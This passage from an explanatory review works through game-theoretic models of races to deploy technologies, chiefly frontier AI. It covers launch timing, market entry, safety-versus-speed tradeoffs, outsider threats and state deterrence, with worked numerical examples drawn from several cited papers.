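A reward can also shrink over time, regardless of who enters first. Software for an election, for example, is worth little after polling day. Suppose a system launched at time t earns 1 − dt if it works, where d measures how fast the reward declines. A lone developer then expects to earn t(1 − dt), which is highest at t = 1/(2d). This date comes before testing ends at time 1 only if d is greater than 1/2, so a lone developer in the launch game cuts testing short only if more than half of the reward would disappear by then. Otherwise, the developer waits until testing ends.

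Adding a rival makes the launch date earlier still. Here the winner takes all, and a follower whose rival has failed can choose its own best date. With d = 1, a leader who launches at time t expects t(1 − t). If the leader fails, the follower does best to launch at time 0.5, when it expects 1/4, so its expected payoff before the leader's launch is (1 − t)/4. The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are equal at t = 1/4, which is therefore the launch date. The same calculation gives the other dates in the table.

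| Rate of decline (d) | Lone developer launches | First launch with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

At d = 1 the first launch comes 0.75 before the end of testing, but the rival accounts for only 0.25 of that, because the declining reward would lead even a lone developer to launch at 0.5 instead of 1. The modeller therefore has to measure early deployment from 0.5. Somebody who measured from 1 would attribute the full 0.75 to competition and expect too much from an agreement between the competitors. Two players who coordinated perfectly would launch the first system even earlier than the lone developer, at about 0.38, because if it failed there would still be time for the second.

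Interest is the most common form of decline by date in these models. It makes a payment worth less now the later it arrives. Ordinary interest rates have little effect in the launch game because each extra day of testing adds so much to the chance of success. If testing takes a year, a lone developer would launch before the end only if the interest rate were above 100%. When testing has diminishing returns, a lone developer stops earlier. Hill and Stein's scientist with no rival stops when the growth rate of quality falls to the interest rate, so at the 10% rate in the example, the scientist publishes at 91% of full quality.

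### Order and date together

Many races combine both kinds of decline. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products improve with development, again with diminishing returns. The first to release gets a share α of the market, where α is more than half, and the second gets 1 − α. Both firms also discount future income. Once one firm has released, the other can no longer be beaten to the market, so it waits until the date that a lone firm would choose.

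With the interest rate and quality curve from the scientists' example, a lone firm releases after 2.4 years. If the leader gets 55% of the market, the first release comes after about 1.05 years. At 60% it comes after 0.72 years, and at 75% after 0.28. These effects are much larger than in the launch game, where a leader's share of 55% moves the launch date only from 1 to 0.91. One reason is that a release always works in Qi's model, so the follower cannot take over the market from a leader that failed. The other is that after two years of development the product is improving so slowly that a firm loses almost nothing by releasing a few weeks sooner, so even a small gain in market share is worth it.

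The market shares always add up to 1, but the total income isn't fixed, because an early release has lower quality and earns less. At the first release date, each firm expects only a follower's income, which is 1 − α of the market's value at the lone firm's date. If both had waited until that date, each would have received half of that value. When the leader's share, α, is 75%, the race therefore halves each firm's income. In the launch game, the players lose nothing at the same share.

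Qi's paper states that both firms release at the earlier date, but its own payoffs suggest that one releases early and the other late. In the example with a 75% share, a firm expects a payoff of about 0.12 if it releases at the same time as its rival and 0.18 if it lets the rival release first. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the leader and the follower adopt at different times and earn the same payoff. A modeller who assumes that both firms release early would overstate the number of unfinished products on the market.

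In both the launch game and Qi's model, a lead of one minute is worth as much as a lead of one year. Players undercut one another because moving slightly sooner can win the whole advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead makes the chance of winning depend on the length of the lead. Three laboratories compete for a fixed commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A laboratory one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. With a lead of a year, its chance is 55%. Moving a day sooner gains almost nothing, so the laboratories don't undercut one another towards a point of indifference. Each weighs the extra chance of winning against the extra danger of going faster.

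The paper uses this model to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of competing for it. Racing laboratories take 18 months to progress from models that automate machine learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field. They take 55 months if a lottery awards the same prize without regard to speed, and about 29 if the odds of winning depend half as strongly on the lead as they do in the race. The prize is equally large in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from how much speed affects the odds of winning. Interest, which is how the model represents a reward that declines by date, has very little effect. At the racing speed, a laboratory would accept another month's delay only if it reduced risk by at least 8.3 percentage points, and interest accounts for only 0.25 of those points.

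The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The paper assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the link between speed and winning to produce that figure. Any part of the figure that the other forces don't explain is therefore attributed to competition. Racing also leaves the laboratories worse off as a group, even though the prize is fixed, because greater speed makes it more likely that a catastrophe destroys everything they own. A rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months, but it would still leave out what everybody else would lose.

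### When a middle place pays best

In every example so far, the leader's reward has been at least as large as the follower's. If the leader's share in the launch game were 40%, following would be better than leading at every date, and the preemption game would become a war of attrition. With more than two players, the best place may be neither first nor last.

*Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) presents a class of games that covers all these cases. Each player chooses when to stop, and its reward depends only on how many others have stopped before it. The game is a war of attrition if later stoppers get larger rewards, and a preemption game if they get smaller ones. The title refers to a radio station that gives a prize to the fifth caller. Another example is a new market in which the firms that enter soon after the leader do best, because they don't have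 to create the demand or make their brands known against many established ones.

Unlike in the launch game, players cannot see whether others have stopped, and waiting costs money without improving anything. If first place pays best and waiting has no benefit, everybody stops immediately, so a falling reward alone doesn't produce a gradual race. The launch game has an interior launch date only because testing makes success more likely.

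Suppose there are three players, the second to stop gets 1, the others get nothing, and each player loses 1 per unit of time spent waiting. In one equilibrium, each player at first stops at random, at a rate that keeps the others indifferent between stopping and waiting. Over time, it becomes more likely that exactly one of the others has already stopped, which raises a player's chance of winning by enough to offset the loss from waiting. By time 3/8, each player has stopped with probability 1/4, and all remaining players then stop simultaneously.

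The rush comes at that point because joining it is worth the same as stopping just before it. A player who stops just before wins if exactly one of the other two has already stopped, which has a probability of 3/8. A player who joins the rush expects 1/3 of the prize if both rivals are still in (probability 9/16) and 1/2 if only one is (probability 3/8), for an overall expected share of 3/8. If the rush came any later, players would stop before it to avoid the crowd. Without the prospect of a rush, the slow phase could have lasted until time 1/2.

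In the game's second equilibrium, all three players stop at time 0 and expect 1/3 each. In the gradual equilibrium, each expects nothing because the waiting costs cancel out the prize. The prize is 1 in both equilibria, so a fixed prize does not guarantee a fixed total after costs, and the players do better here by rushing to stop. Whether stopping early is wasteful depends on what waiting would have achieved.

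If the middle place has the lowest reward, the rush comes before the waiting. With rewards of 1, 0 and 1, each player stops immediately with probability 3/4, and those who remain wait for one another to stop. Park and Smith show more generally that slow waiting and sudden rushes can alternate as the rewards rise and fall from place to place. A two-player game can also combine a reason to wait with a reason to move first. In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, the player who moves second may earn more per period once its rival has moved, but it also incurs a penalty for being last that depends on how much of its reserve is left.

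Applying these ideas to deployment requires adding back the benefit of waiting. *Greed, Fear, and Rushes* (Park and Smith, 2009) multiplies a reward that depends on a player's place in the stopping order by a value that grows to a peak and then declines, so that order and date both matter. *Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) analyses a more general version with a very large number of players. When a middle place has the highest reward, every equilibrium contains a rush. If the reward for first place is above the average, the rush comes before the peak, and the remaining players then stop at a decreasing rate until the peak. If the reward for last place is above the average, nobody stops until the peak, after which players stop at an increasing rate and the game ends in a rush.

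First place can therefore cause early deployment even if another place has a higher reward, as long as the reward for first is above average. In the two-player launch game with a fixed total, this happens when the leader's share is above one half. With more players, a developer that would prefer to come third may still launch too soon, because it cannot guarantee third place and coming first is better than leaving its place to chance.

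## Counting the players

All the launch dates so far are for races between two players. Adding players can make the first launch earlier or later, or leave its date unchanged, depending on how they change the reward for coming first.

### More players in the launch game

In the winner-takes-all launch game, a leader who launches at time t expects t, however many rivals it has. Following gets worse as players join, because the followers have to compete with one another if the leader fails. With N players, a failed launch leaves N − 1. One of them will win in the end, since the last player left can finish testing, and each has the same chance. A follower therefore expects (1 − t)/(N − 1), and leading and following are worth the same when

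t = (1 − t)/(N − 1), which gives t* = 1/N.

The first launch comes at time 1/2 with two players, 1/3 with three and 1/5 with five. If three players race and the launch at 1/3 fails, the remaining two play the two-player game, so the next launch comes at 1/2. If that fails too, the last player tests until time 1. Each of the three launches is equally likely to be the one that works, so the race produces one failed launch on average. With N players the average is (N − 1)/2, which is half a failure with two players and two failures with five. If each failure does damage worth 3 to the public, the expected damage rises from 1.5 with two players to 3 with three and 6 with five.

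Adding players may not change the launch date if a fixed total is divided in other ways. Suppose the leader gets a share k if its system works and the followers divide the rest. The same calculation gives t* = 1/(kN) if k is at least the average share, 1/N. The launch date is therefore the average share divided by the leader's share.

| Players | Winner takes all | Leader gets half | Leader gets 1.5 times the average share | Equal split |
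|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If the reward is split equally, every player still finishes testing, however many players there are. Adding players also leaves the launch date unchanged if the leader's share shrinks in proportion to the average share. More players make the launch earlier only if they increase the leader's share relative to the average.

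Counting players can mislead when some are slower than others. The rule for two unequal players extends to any number of players. In a winner-takes-all race, the first launch comes when all the players' chances of success add up to 1. If a third player joins two equal ones but tests at a fifth of their speed, the first launch comes when each of the original two has a 0.45 chance of success, instead of 0.50. A third player testing at full speed would lower that chance to 0.33. Ten rivals that each test at a tenth of a developer's speed bring the first launch forward as much as one rival that tests at the developer's own speed.

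The rule also applies when more players divide a fixed amount of testing capacity. Suppose two full-speed developers split into four half-speed ones. The four chances of success still add up to 1 at time 1/2, so the launch date doesn't change. But the system launched then works with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

### Entering a market that others will enter

A follower in the launch game cannot take back what a successful leader has won. In most markets, however, later entrants reduce the profits of earlier ones, so the leader's advantage lasts only until the next firm arrives.

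The earlier ten-year example of firms adopting a new technology can show the effect of adding firms. Entering in year t still costs (10 − t)² million dollars, but a firm now earns nothing until it enters. A firm alone in the market earns $9 million a year. Two firms each earn $4 million, three earn $2.25 million, four earn $1.44 million and five earn $1 million. Profits follow this pattern in a simple Cournot market, where firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls linearly with total output.

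As before, the last firm picks the date that suits it best. Each earlier firm enters when the extra profit from arriving before the next one just covers the extra cost. With two firms, the second enters in year 8 and the first in year 3. The first gets five years alone, worth $45 million, and pays $49 million to enter instead of $4 million.

| Firms | First entry (year) | Second entry (year) |
|---|---|---|
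| 1 | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

Adding a second firm brings the first entry forward by two and a half years, but adding a third delays it by almost one year. With three firms, there is also competition to be second, which moves the second entry from year 8 to year 7.1. The leader then has three and a quarter years alone instead of five, so firms have less reason to enter early.

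Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, proved that in a Cournot market, adding competitors beyond the second does not make the first entry earlier. They also showed that every entry except the first comes earlier than would be best for society. Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006), in *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, found the same zigzag as in the table in a model with randomly changing demand. When firms enter one at a time, the first of three enters later than the first of two but earlier than a lone firm would. In their numerical example, the first of four enters between the first of two and the first of three, and the pattern continues as more firms are added. They conclude that a policymaker who wants an early start should hope for an even number of competitors, although the difference almost disappears when there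 are many.

Firms may also enter together when fierce competition for the later places removes the reason to be first. If the yearly profits are instead $9 million for one firm, $7 million each for two and $2 million each for three, the last firm waits until year 9. Third place is now so much worse than second that the race to avoid it brings the second entry forward to year 4. Entering in year 3 to have the market alone for a year would add $9 million in profit but $13 million in cost, so no firm does it, and two firms enter at once in year 4. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) proved that this clustering happens whenever the profits of consecutive entrants are close enough.

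With only two firms and the same profits, the first entry would come in year 4.5. Adding the third firm therefore brings the first entry forward here, an exception that Bouis and colleagues also found. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, because these profits do not follow the Cournot pattern. In *Clustering vs. single entry in an oligopoly*, Rossetto (2024) showed that firms in Cournot competition with linear demand always enter one by one.

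Clustering affects how a modeller should interpret release dates. Several studies, including some on cash machines in banks and scanners in grocery shops, found that one firm's adoption hastened adoption by others. Researchers took this as a sign that firms learned from their rivals or benefited from their presence. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that preemption alone can produce the same pattern. An observer can also use the dates to infer profits. In the last example, an observer who knew the costs and saw entries in years 4, 4 and 9 could work out that three firms earn $2 million each and two earn $7 million each. The observer could also infer that a firm on its own would earn no more than $12 million, because otherwise a firm would have entered before year 4.

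The launch game can produce a cluster as well. When three players compete for two prizes of 0.5, the first launch comes at 0.67, although two players competing for the same prizes would both wait until time 1. If the first system works, the other two race for the remaining prize and one of them launches immediately. If it fails, both are sure of a prize and finish testing. Unlike the third firm in the Cournot market, the third player here makes the first move come sooner, because no later entrant can reduce the leader's prize.

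### Teams that trade safety for speed

New entrants to these markets endanger nobody. In the AI race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled in 2013, the risk depends on how much the winner skimps on safety, and they asked whether adding teams increases the risk.

Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The larger μ is, the more the winner is decided by ability rather than risk-taking. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. The paper solves the game under three assumptions about what the teams know.

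In the first case, no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. All choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

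In the second case, each team knows only its own ability x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More able teams take fewer risks, and the most able team wins.

In the third case, every team knows every team's ability. The most able team wins again, but its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second-best. The second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ to overtake a leader with safety s. Its payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of Δ/e, so its project is more dangerous when its lead is small.

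The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| Weight of ability (μ) | Teams | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Risk falls as ability counts for more and as enmity decreases. For two teams with μ = 1, halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the three risks in the first row to 0%, 56% and 42%. Surprisingly, knowing more about abilities tends to raise the risk, although at an enmity of 0.5 the risk is lower when teams know every team's ability than when each knows only its own.

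Adding teams usually increases the risk, but the reason depends on what the teams know about abilities. If a team knows no one's ability, including its own, more rivals make it less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking extra risk. If the teams know every ability, adding teams shrinks the best team's average lead over the second-best, from a third of the ability range with two teams to a sixth with five.

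Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own ability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if every other team is even weaker. This is much less likely with five teams than with two, so at μ = 10 the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

These percentages illustrate the model's assumptions and are not estimates for any real race. Two of those assumptions influence the effect of adding teams. First, every team draws its ability from the same range, so newcomers are no weaker on average than existing teams. Second, only one AI ever appears, so extra teams can change how careful the winner is but cannot add failures of their own.

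### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Real developers need chips and engineers, and both are scarce. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe, which the paper calls doom.

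When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, they put a larger part of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. In the launch game, splitting developers also makes the first system less safe, but it doesn't change when that system arrives, because players there cannot move resources from testing into speed.

The paper also finds that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm values reaching AGI first and safely at 1, a rival doing so at 0, and doom at −1. If the chance of doom is 40%, the first firm to reach AGI expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If more firms join and their haste raises the chance to 60%, the first firm expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so each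 would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But a firm that lets a rival get there expects −0.6, because it faces the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. In an account of the research from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This makes it hard to infer a company's beliefs from its conduct. A company that keeps racing may expect AGI to be good for it, or it may expect harm that it could not avoid by dropping out.

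Giving every firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner, however many firms there are. The chance of doom rises if the number of firms is above the critical number but falls if it is below, because firms in a smaller field spend enough of the extra resources on safety to offset the added speed.

### The most reckless player

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that two players are the worst case and that adding more makes a race safer.

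The model's starting point is the fear among physicists in the 1940s that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Each player chooses how much power or freedom, x, to allow its technology. If any player's x exceeds an unknown limit, everybody suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of all the players' x^α, where α measures how decisive an advantage in x is. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ between players.

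All the players end up with the same x, even if some care much less about winning than others. The risk depends only on the highest x anyone chooses, so a player with stricter limits than a rival can loosen them to match the rival's and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't have this feature, because there the world is safer when a careful team wins.

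The player with the largest π has the most to gain from exceeding the common level, so its preferences alone determine which levels can last. Replacing the other players with more cautious ones would not change those levels.

Extra players matter because they dilute the gain from recklessness. When everybody has the same x, a player that raises its own by 1% improves its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. That is 0.25α with two players, 0.22α with three and 0.16α with five. The loss from a catastrophe stays nearly the same, since a player who dies is no better off for having more company. If risk rises in proportion to x, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

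p = 1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)).

The table uses π = 0.1 for the most reckless player, who would accept a gamble only if winning were at least ten times as likely as catastrophe.

| Players | Advantage matters moderately (α = 3) | Advantage is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A lone developer would take no risk in this example, so all of the risk comes from adding a second player. Even players who fear catastrophe ten times as much as they value victory can end up with a 42% chance of catastrophe.

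The result holds if π is no more than 1. This is a mild requirement, because a player with a higher π would accept a fair coin toss between winning and catastrophe. The result also describes only the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if everybody else has abandoned all restraint, a player that holds back loses ground without preventing anything. Polborn expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium, and they would reach it if they moved in turn, but players in a race full of mistrust might not.

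Most importantly, the comparison holds the most reckless player's π fixed as others join. If two players each have π = 0.05 and α is 30, the risk is 27%. Adding a third player with the same π lowers the risk to 25%, but adding one with π = 0.1 raises it to 39%. A larger field is more likely to include an unusually reckless player, which can raise the risk by more than dilution lowers it.

### What each model holds constant

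Each of these papers adds a player while keeping something else fixed, and most of the disagreement comes from that choice.

| Model | What stays the same when players join | Effect of more players beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Launch game, winner takes all | The leader's prize and each player's testing speed | Earlier first launch |
| Launch game, equal split | The total reward | None |
| Entry into a Cournot market | Demand for the product and the cost of entry | No earlier first entry |
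| Armstrong and colleagues | One prize, and the range of abilities | More danger, with one exception |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | More speed and more danger |
| Polborn | The most reckless player's preferences | Less danger in the safest equilibrium |

Polborn's two results are compatible. In his 2025 model, restraint uses no resources, and a newcomer affects the others only by making the prize harder to win. In the 2026 model, a newcomer also draws on the pool of resources that must be split between safety and speed. The first model fits a decision about which restrictions to place on a finished system, while the second fits the allocation of staff and computing power during development.

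*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gets both kinds of answer from one model by changing a single assumption. Each laboratory brings its own computing power, so newcomers don't divide a fixed supply. In the main version, the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. As more join, each laboratory accounts for a smaller share of the danger and gives it less weight. Two laboratories devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and take about 28 months to get through the most dangerous period, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three, these figures are 50%, 18 months and 75%. Four or five laboratories go as fast as the model allows and get through the period in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

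In the other version, every laboratory adds the same danger at a given speed, so a newcomer increases the total. Growth in the field no longer makes a laboratory care less about the danger it adds, and each extra rival reduces its chance of the prize, much as in Polborn's model. The pressure to hurry peaks at three laboratories. The paper's formula implies that a laboratory would accept a month's delay only if it cut cumulative risk by about 7.5 points with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three, each laboratory may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory, up to the paper's maximum of five, because more systems could cause the catastrophe.

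## Adding a threat from a third party

In the models so far, only the racers can affect the reward. A third party, such as a foreign laboratory or a hostile government, isn't bound by the racers' choices but can change what they get. It may take the reward before any racer has a working system, deploy something worse than the racers would, or punish whoever deploys. The modeller has to specify which of these actions the racers fear, because a threat to the reward usually brings the launch forward, while a threat of punishment can delay it.

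### An outsider who takes the reward

Suppose an outsider exists with probability h. If it exists, it arrives at a random moment between time 0 and time 1, with every moment equally likely, and shuts out anyone who doesn't yet have a working system. By time t it has arrived with probability ht. A lone developer who plans to launch at t therefore expects

t(1 − ht),

the same formula as for a reward that shrinks with the date, with h in place of the rate of decline d. The best launch date is therefore 1/(2h), or time 1 if h is below 1/2. An outsider with a 75% chance of existing brings the launch forward to 0.67, and a certain one brings it forward to 0.5. In the certain case, the developer gets the reward one time in four, because it has to avoid both an early arrival and a failed launch.

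An observer therefore can't tell from a lone developer's launch date whether the developer fears an outsider or a declining market, although blocking the outsider would help only in the first case.

Now add a second developer and make the outsider certain to come. A working system keeps the outsider out for good, so if the leader succeeds, the follower can finish testing and collect its share of 1 − k. If the leader fails, the follower has to hurry, and does best to launch at time 1/2. Suppose that nobody has launched by time t, which is no later than 1/2, and that the outsider hasn't arrived. The leader's expected payoff is kt. The follower's is

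(1 − k)t + 1/4.

The 1/4 is the product of three probabilities: that the leader fails (1 − t), that the outsider stays away until time 1/2 (0.5/(1 − t)), and that the follower's system then works (0.5). Leading and following are worth the same at t = 1/(4(2k − 1)), as long as k is at least 0.75.

| Leader's share (k) | First launch, no outsider | First launch, certain outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
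| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | No fixed date, but not before 0.50 |

Under winner-takes-all, adding the outsider halves the testing time, and the first launch fails 75% of the time. The developers still lose little by racing each other. One of them beats the outsider 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a lone developer and 39% for two that coordinate perfectly. If they agreed to wait until time 1/2, the figure would still be 37.5%.

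With an equal split, the leader expects t/2 and the follower t/2 + 1/4. Following is better by 1/4 at every date up to 1/2, because both developers benefit if the leader beats the outsider but only the leader risks a failed launch. The race becomes a war of attrition, in which each developer waits for the other to launch first. If one of them always volunteers at time 1/2, the pair beats the outsider 37.5% of the time, but the volunteer's expected payoff from the start of the game is only 1/8, compared with 1/4 for the other. If neither will volunteer, each waits for a random time after 1/2. Each then expects 1/8, and the pair beats the outsider only 25% of the time, no more often than a single developer would. Any leader's share below 75% produces a similar standoff. An equal split removed the rush in the two-player game, but with an outsider it can make both developers launch too late.

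### An outsider who may deploy something worse

A developer may fear what the outsider would do with the technology more than it wants the reward. Suppose the outsider's deployment would cost a lone developer c, on a scale where its own success is worth 1. If the developer's launch fails, an outsider that exists will deploy later. The best launch date is then

t = (1 + ch) / (2h(1 + c)),

or time 1 if the formula gives a later date. If the outsider has an even chance of existing, a developer that only wants the reward (c = 0) tests until time 1. If the outsider's deployment would be as bad as success is good, the developer launches at 0.75, and if it would be three times as bad, at about 0.63. An outsider with a 10% chance of existing has no effect until c exceeds 8. Even a dreadful outsider never brings the date below 1/2, because an earlier launch would fail so often that it would let the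 outsider in more often than it kept it out.

The calculation treats the developer's own failure as harmless. A developer who fears a rival's unsafe AI should also worry about releasing unsafe AI itself, and the 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* puts both worries into one inequality. Two players divide their resources between speed and safety. Unsafe AI is worth 0 to a player whoever builds it, its own safe AI is worth a, and the other player's safe AI is worth b, which is less than a. The player wins the race with probability f. Its AI is safe with probability s if it wins, and the rival's with probability z if the rival wins. The player's expected payoff is

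f·s·a + (1 − f)·z·b.

Moving some resources from safety to speed raises f and lowers s. An extra point of f is worth sa − zb, the difference between the player winning and the rival winning. A lost point of s costs a, but only in the cases where the player wins. A small shift towards speed is therefore worthwhile only if

(relative loss of safety) / (relative gain in the chance of winning) < 1 − zb/(sa).

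The right-hand side is the fraction of the value of winning that the player loses if the rival wins instead.

For example, suppose a developer has a 40% chance of winning, and its system would have an 80% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for its rival's. The developer values the rival's safe AI at 0.6 of its own, so a win by the developer is worth 0.8, a win by the rival is worth 0.3, and the right-hand side is 0.625. Moving some staff would raise the developer's chance of winning from 40% to 44%, a relative gain of 10%. The developer should move them if the relative loss of safety would be less than about 6%, which would leave its system with at least a 75% chance of being safe.

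If the rival is careful enough, zb exceeds sa and the right-hand side is negative. The developer should then shift resources towards safety, even though this makes the rival more likely to win.

A reckless rival gives a developer only limited reason to hurry. Suppose the developer cares only whether the AI is safe, not who builds it. As it shifts from its own priorities to the rival's, its chance of winning rises linearly from its present level to 50%, and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. The post's first answer contained a mistake. A reader's correction shows that the developer should move towards speed only if its chance of winning is below 25%, and should stop when it reaches 25%. A developer that starts at 10% should therefore go three-eighths of the way towards the rival's priorities. This rule holds however reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival makes winning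 more valuable but also makes copying it more damaging to safety, and the two effects cancel out.

These results assume that a small increase in speed changes the chance of winning only slightly. They don't carry over to the launch game, or to Armstrong and colleagues' model when teams know each other's abilities, because a tiny lead can decide the race in both cases. A modeller who adds a dangerous outsider should therefore decide how much luck affects who arrives first before concluding that the danger justifies haste.

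### An outsider who punishes deployment

A state that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival may try to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this possibility already restrains the great powers from racing to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built such a system would endanger every state if it lost control of it, and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a state that foresees this has less reason to start. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

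The launch game can show how such a threat delays deployment. Suppose that a punisher disables any system launched before the end of testing with probability q, and leaves fully tested systems alone. In a winner-takes-all race between two equal players, a launch at time t now succeeds with probability (1 − q)t, and the follower gets the reward otherwise. The players are indifferent between leading and following when that probability is 1/2, so the launch date is

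t* = 1 / (2(1 − q)), up to a maximum of 1.

A punisher who succeeds one time in four delays the launch from 0.50 to 0.67. One who succeeds half the time makes both players finish testing, so the threat can work even when the punishment isn't certain to succeed.

The threat of punishment delays launch only if the punisher spares developers who wait. If the punisher may attack any unfinished project, however careful, but can't stop a finished one, each extra month of testing gives it another month to destroy the project. The threat then brings the launch forward, just as the threat of an outsider taking the reward does. Sabotaging unfinished projects could therefore encourage a state to finish sooner or hide its work.

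Several of Hendrycks and colleagues' conditions for stability address this problem. States should make their readiness to act widely known, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They should be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services, and agree not to build fortified sites that would protect a project from disruption. They should also keep advanced chips away from groups that threats don't deter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reduces the requirements to two: each side must be able to see enough of the other's project and to disrupt it.

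Better defences could weaken deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to speed up and slow the other down. But if projects became very resistant to covert interference and cyberattack, states could deter each other only by threatening physical attack, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A state would then have to either accept a rival's project or risk a war to stop it.

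### When the case for racing argues against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the danger of attack to criticise proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. Those proposals assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else follows from them.

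If the advantage would be decisive, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. The racing state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know how far the project has got, or think they can win themselves. Rivals' ignorance of the stakes would contradict the reason for racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals expect to win, the race is close, which leaves no spare time for safety.

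An advantage large enough to overwhelm every other military would also probably require a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals would have time to respond to a gradual one. A sudden jump leaves the least time to develop methods of controlling the system. If the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system gain the same advantage over their own country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive.

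They conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it does better by holding back when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which requires p to be above only 1/9, or about 11%.

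That figure is low because the lone racer's payoff is low. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need 50% confidence. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. A government that expects to win quickly and keep control would put that payoff above 10. Katzke and Futerman reply that a weaker or slower advantage would make racing less dangerous, but would also give states less reason to race.

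Another example shows why a state might race without wanting to. The United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. Inspections that lowered its estimate for China below 10% would reverse the decision, even though neither state's preferences had changed.

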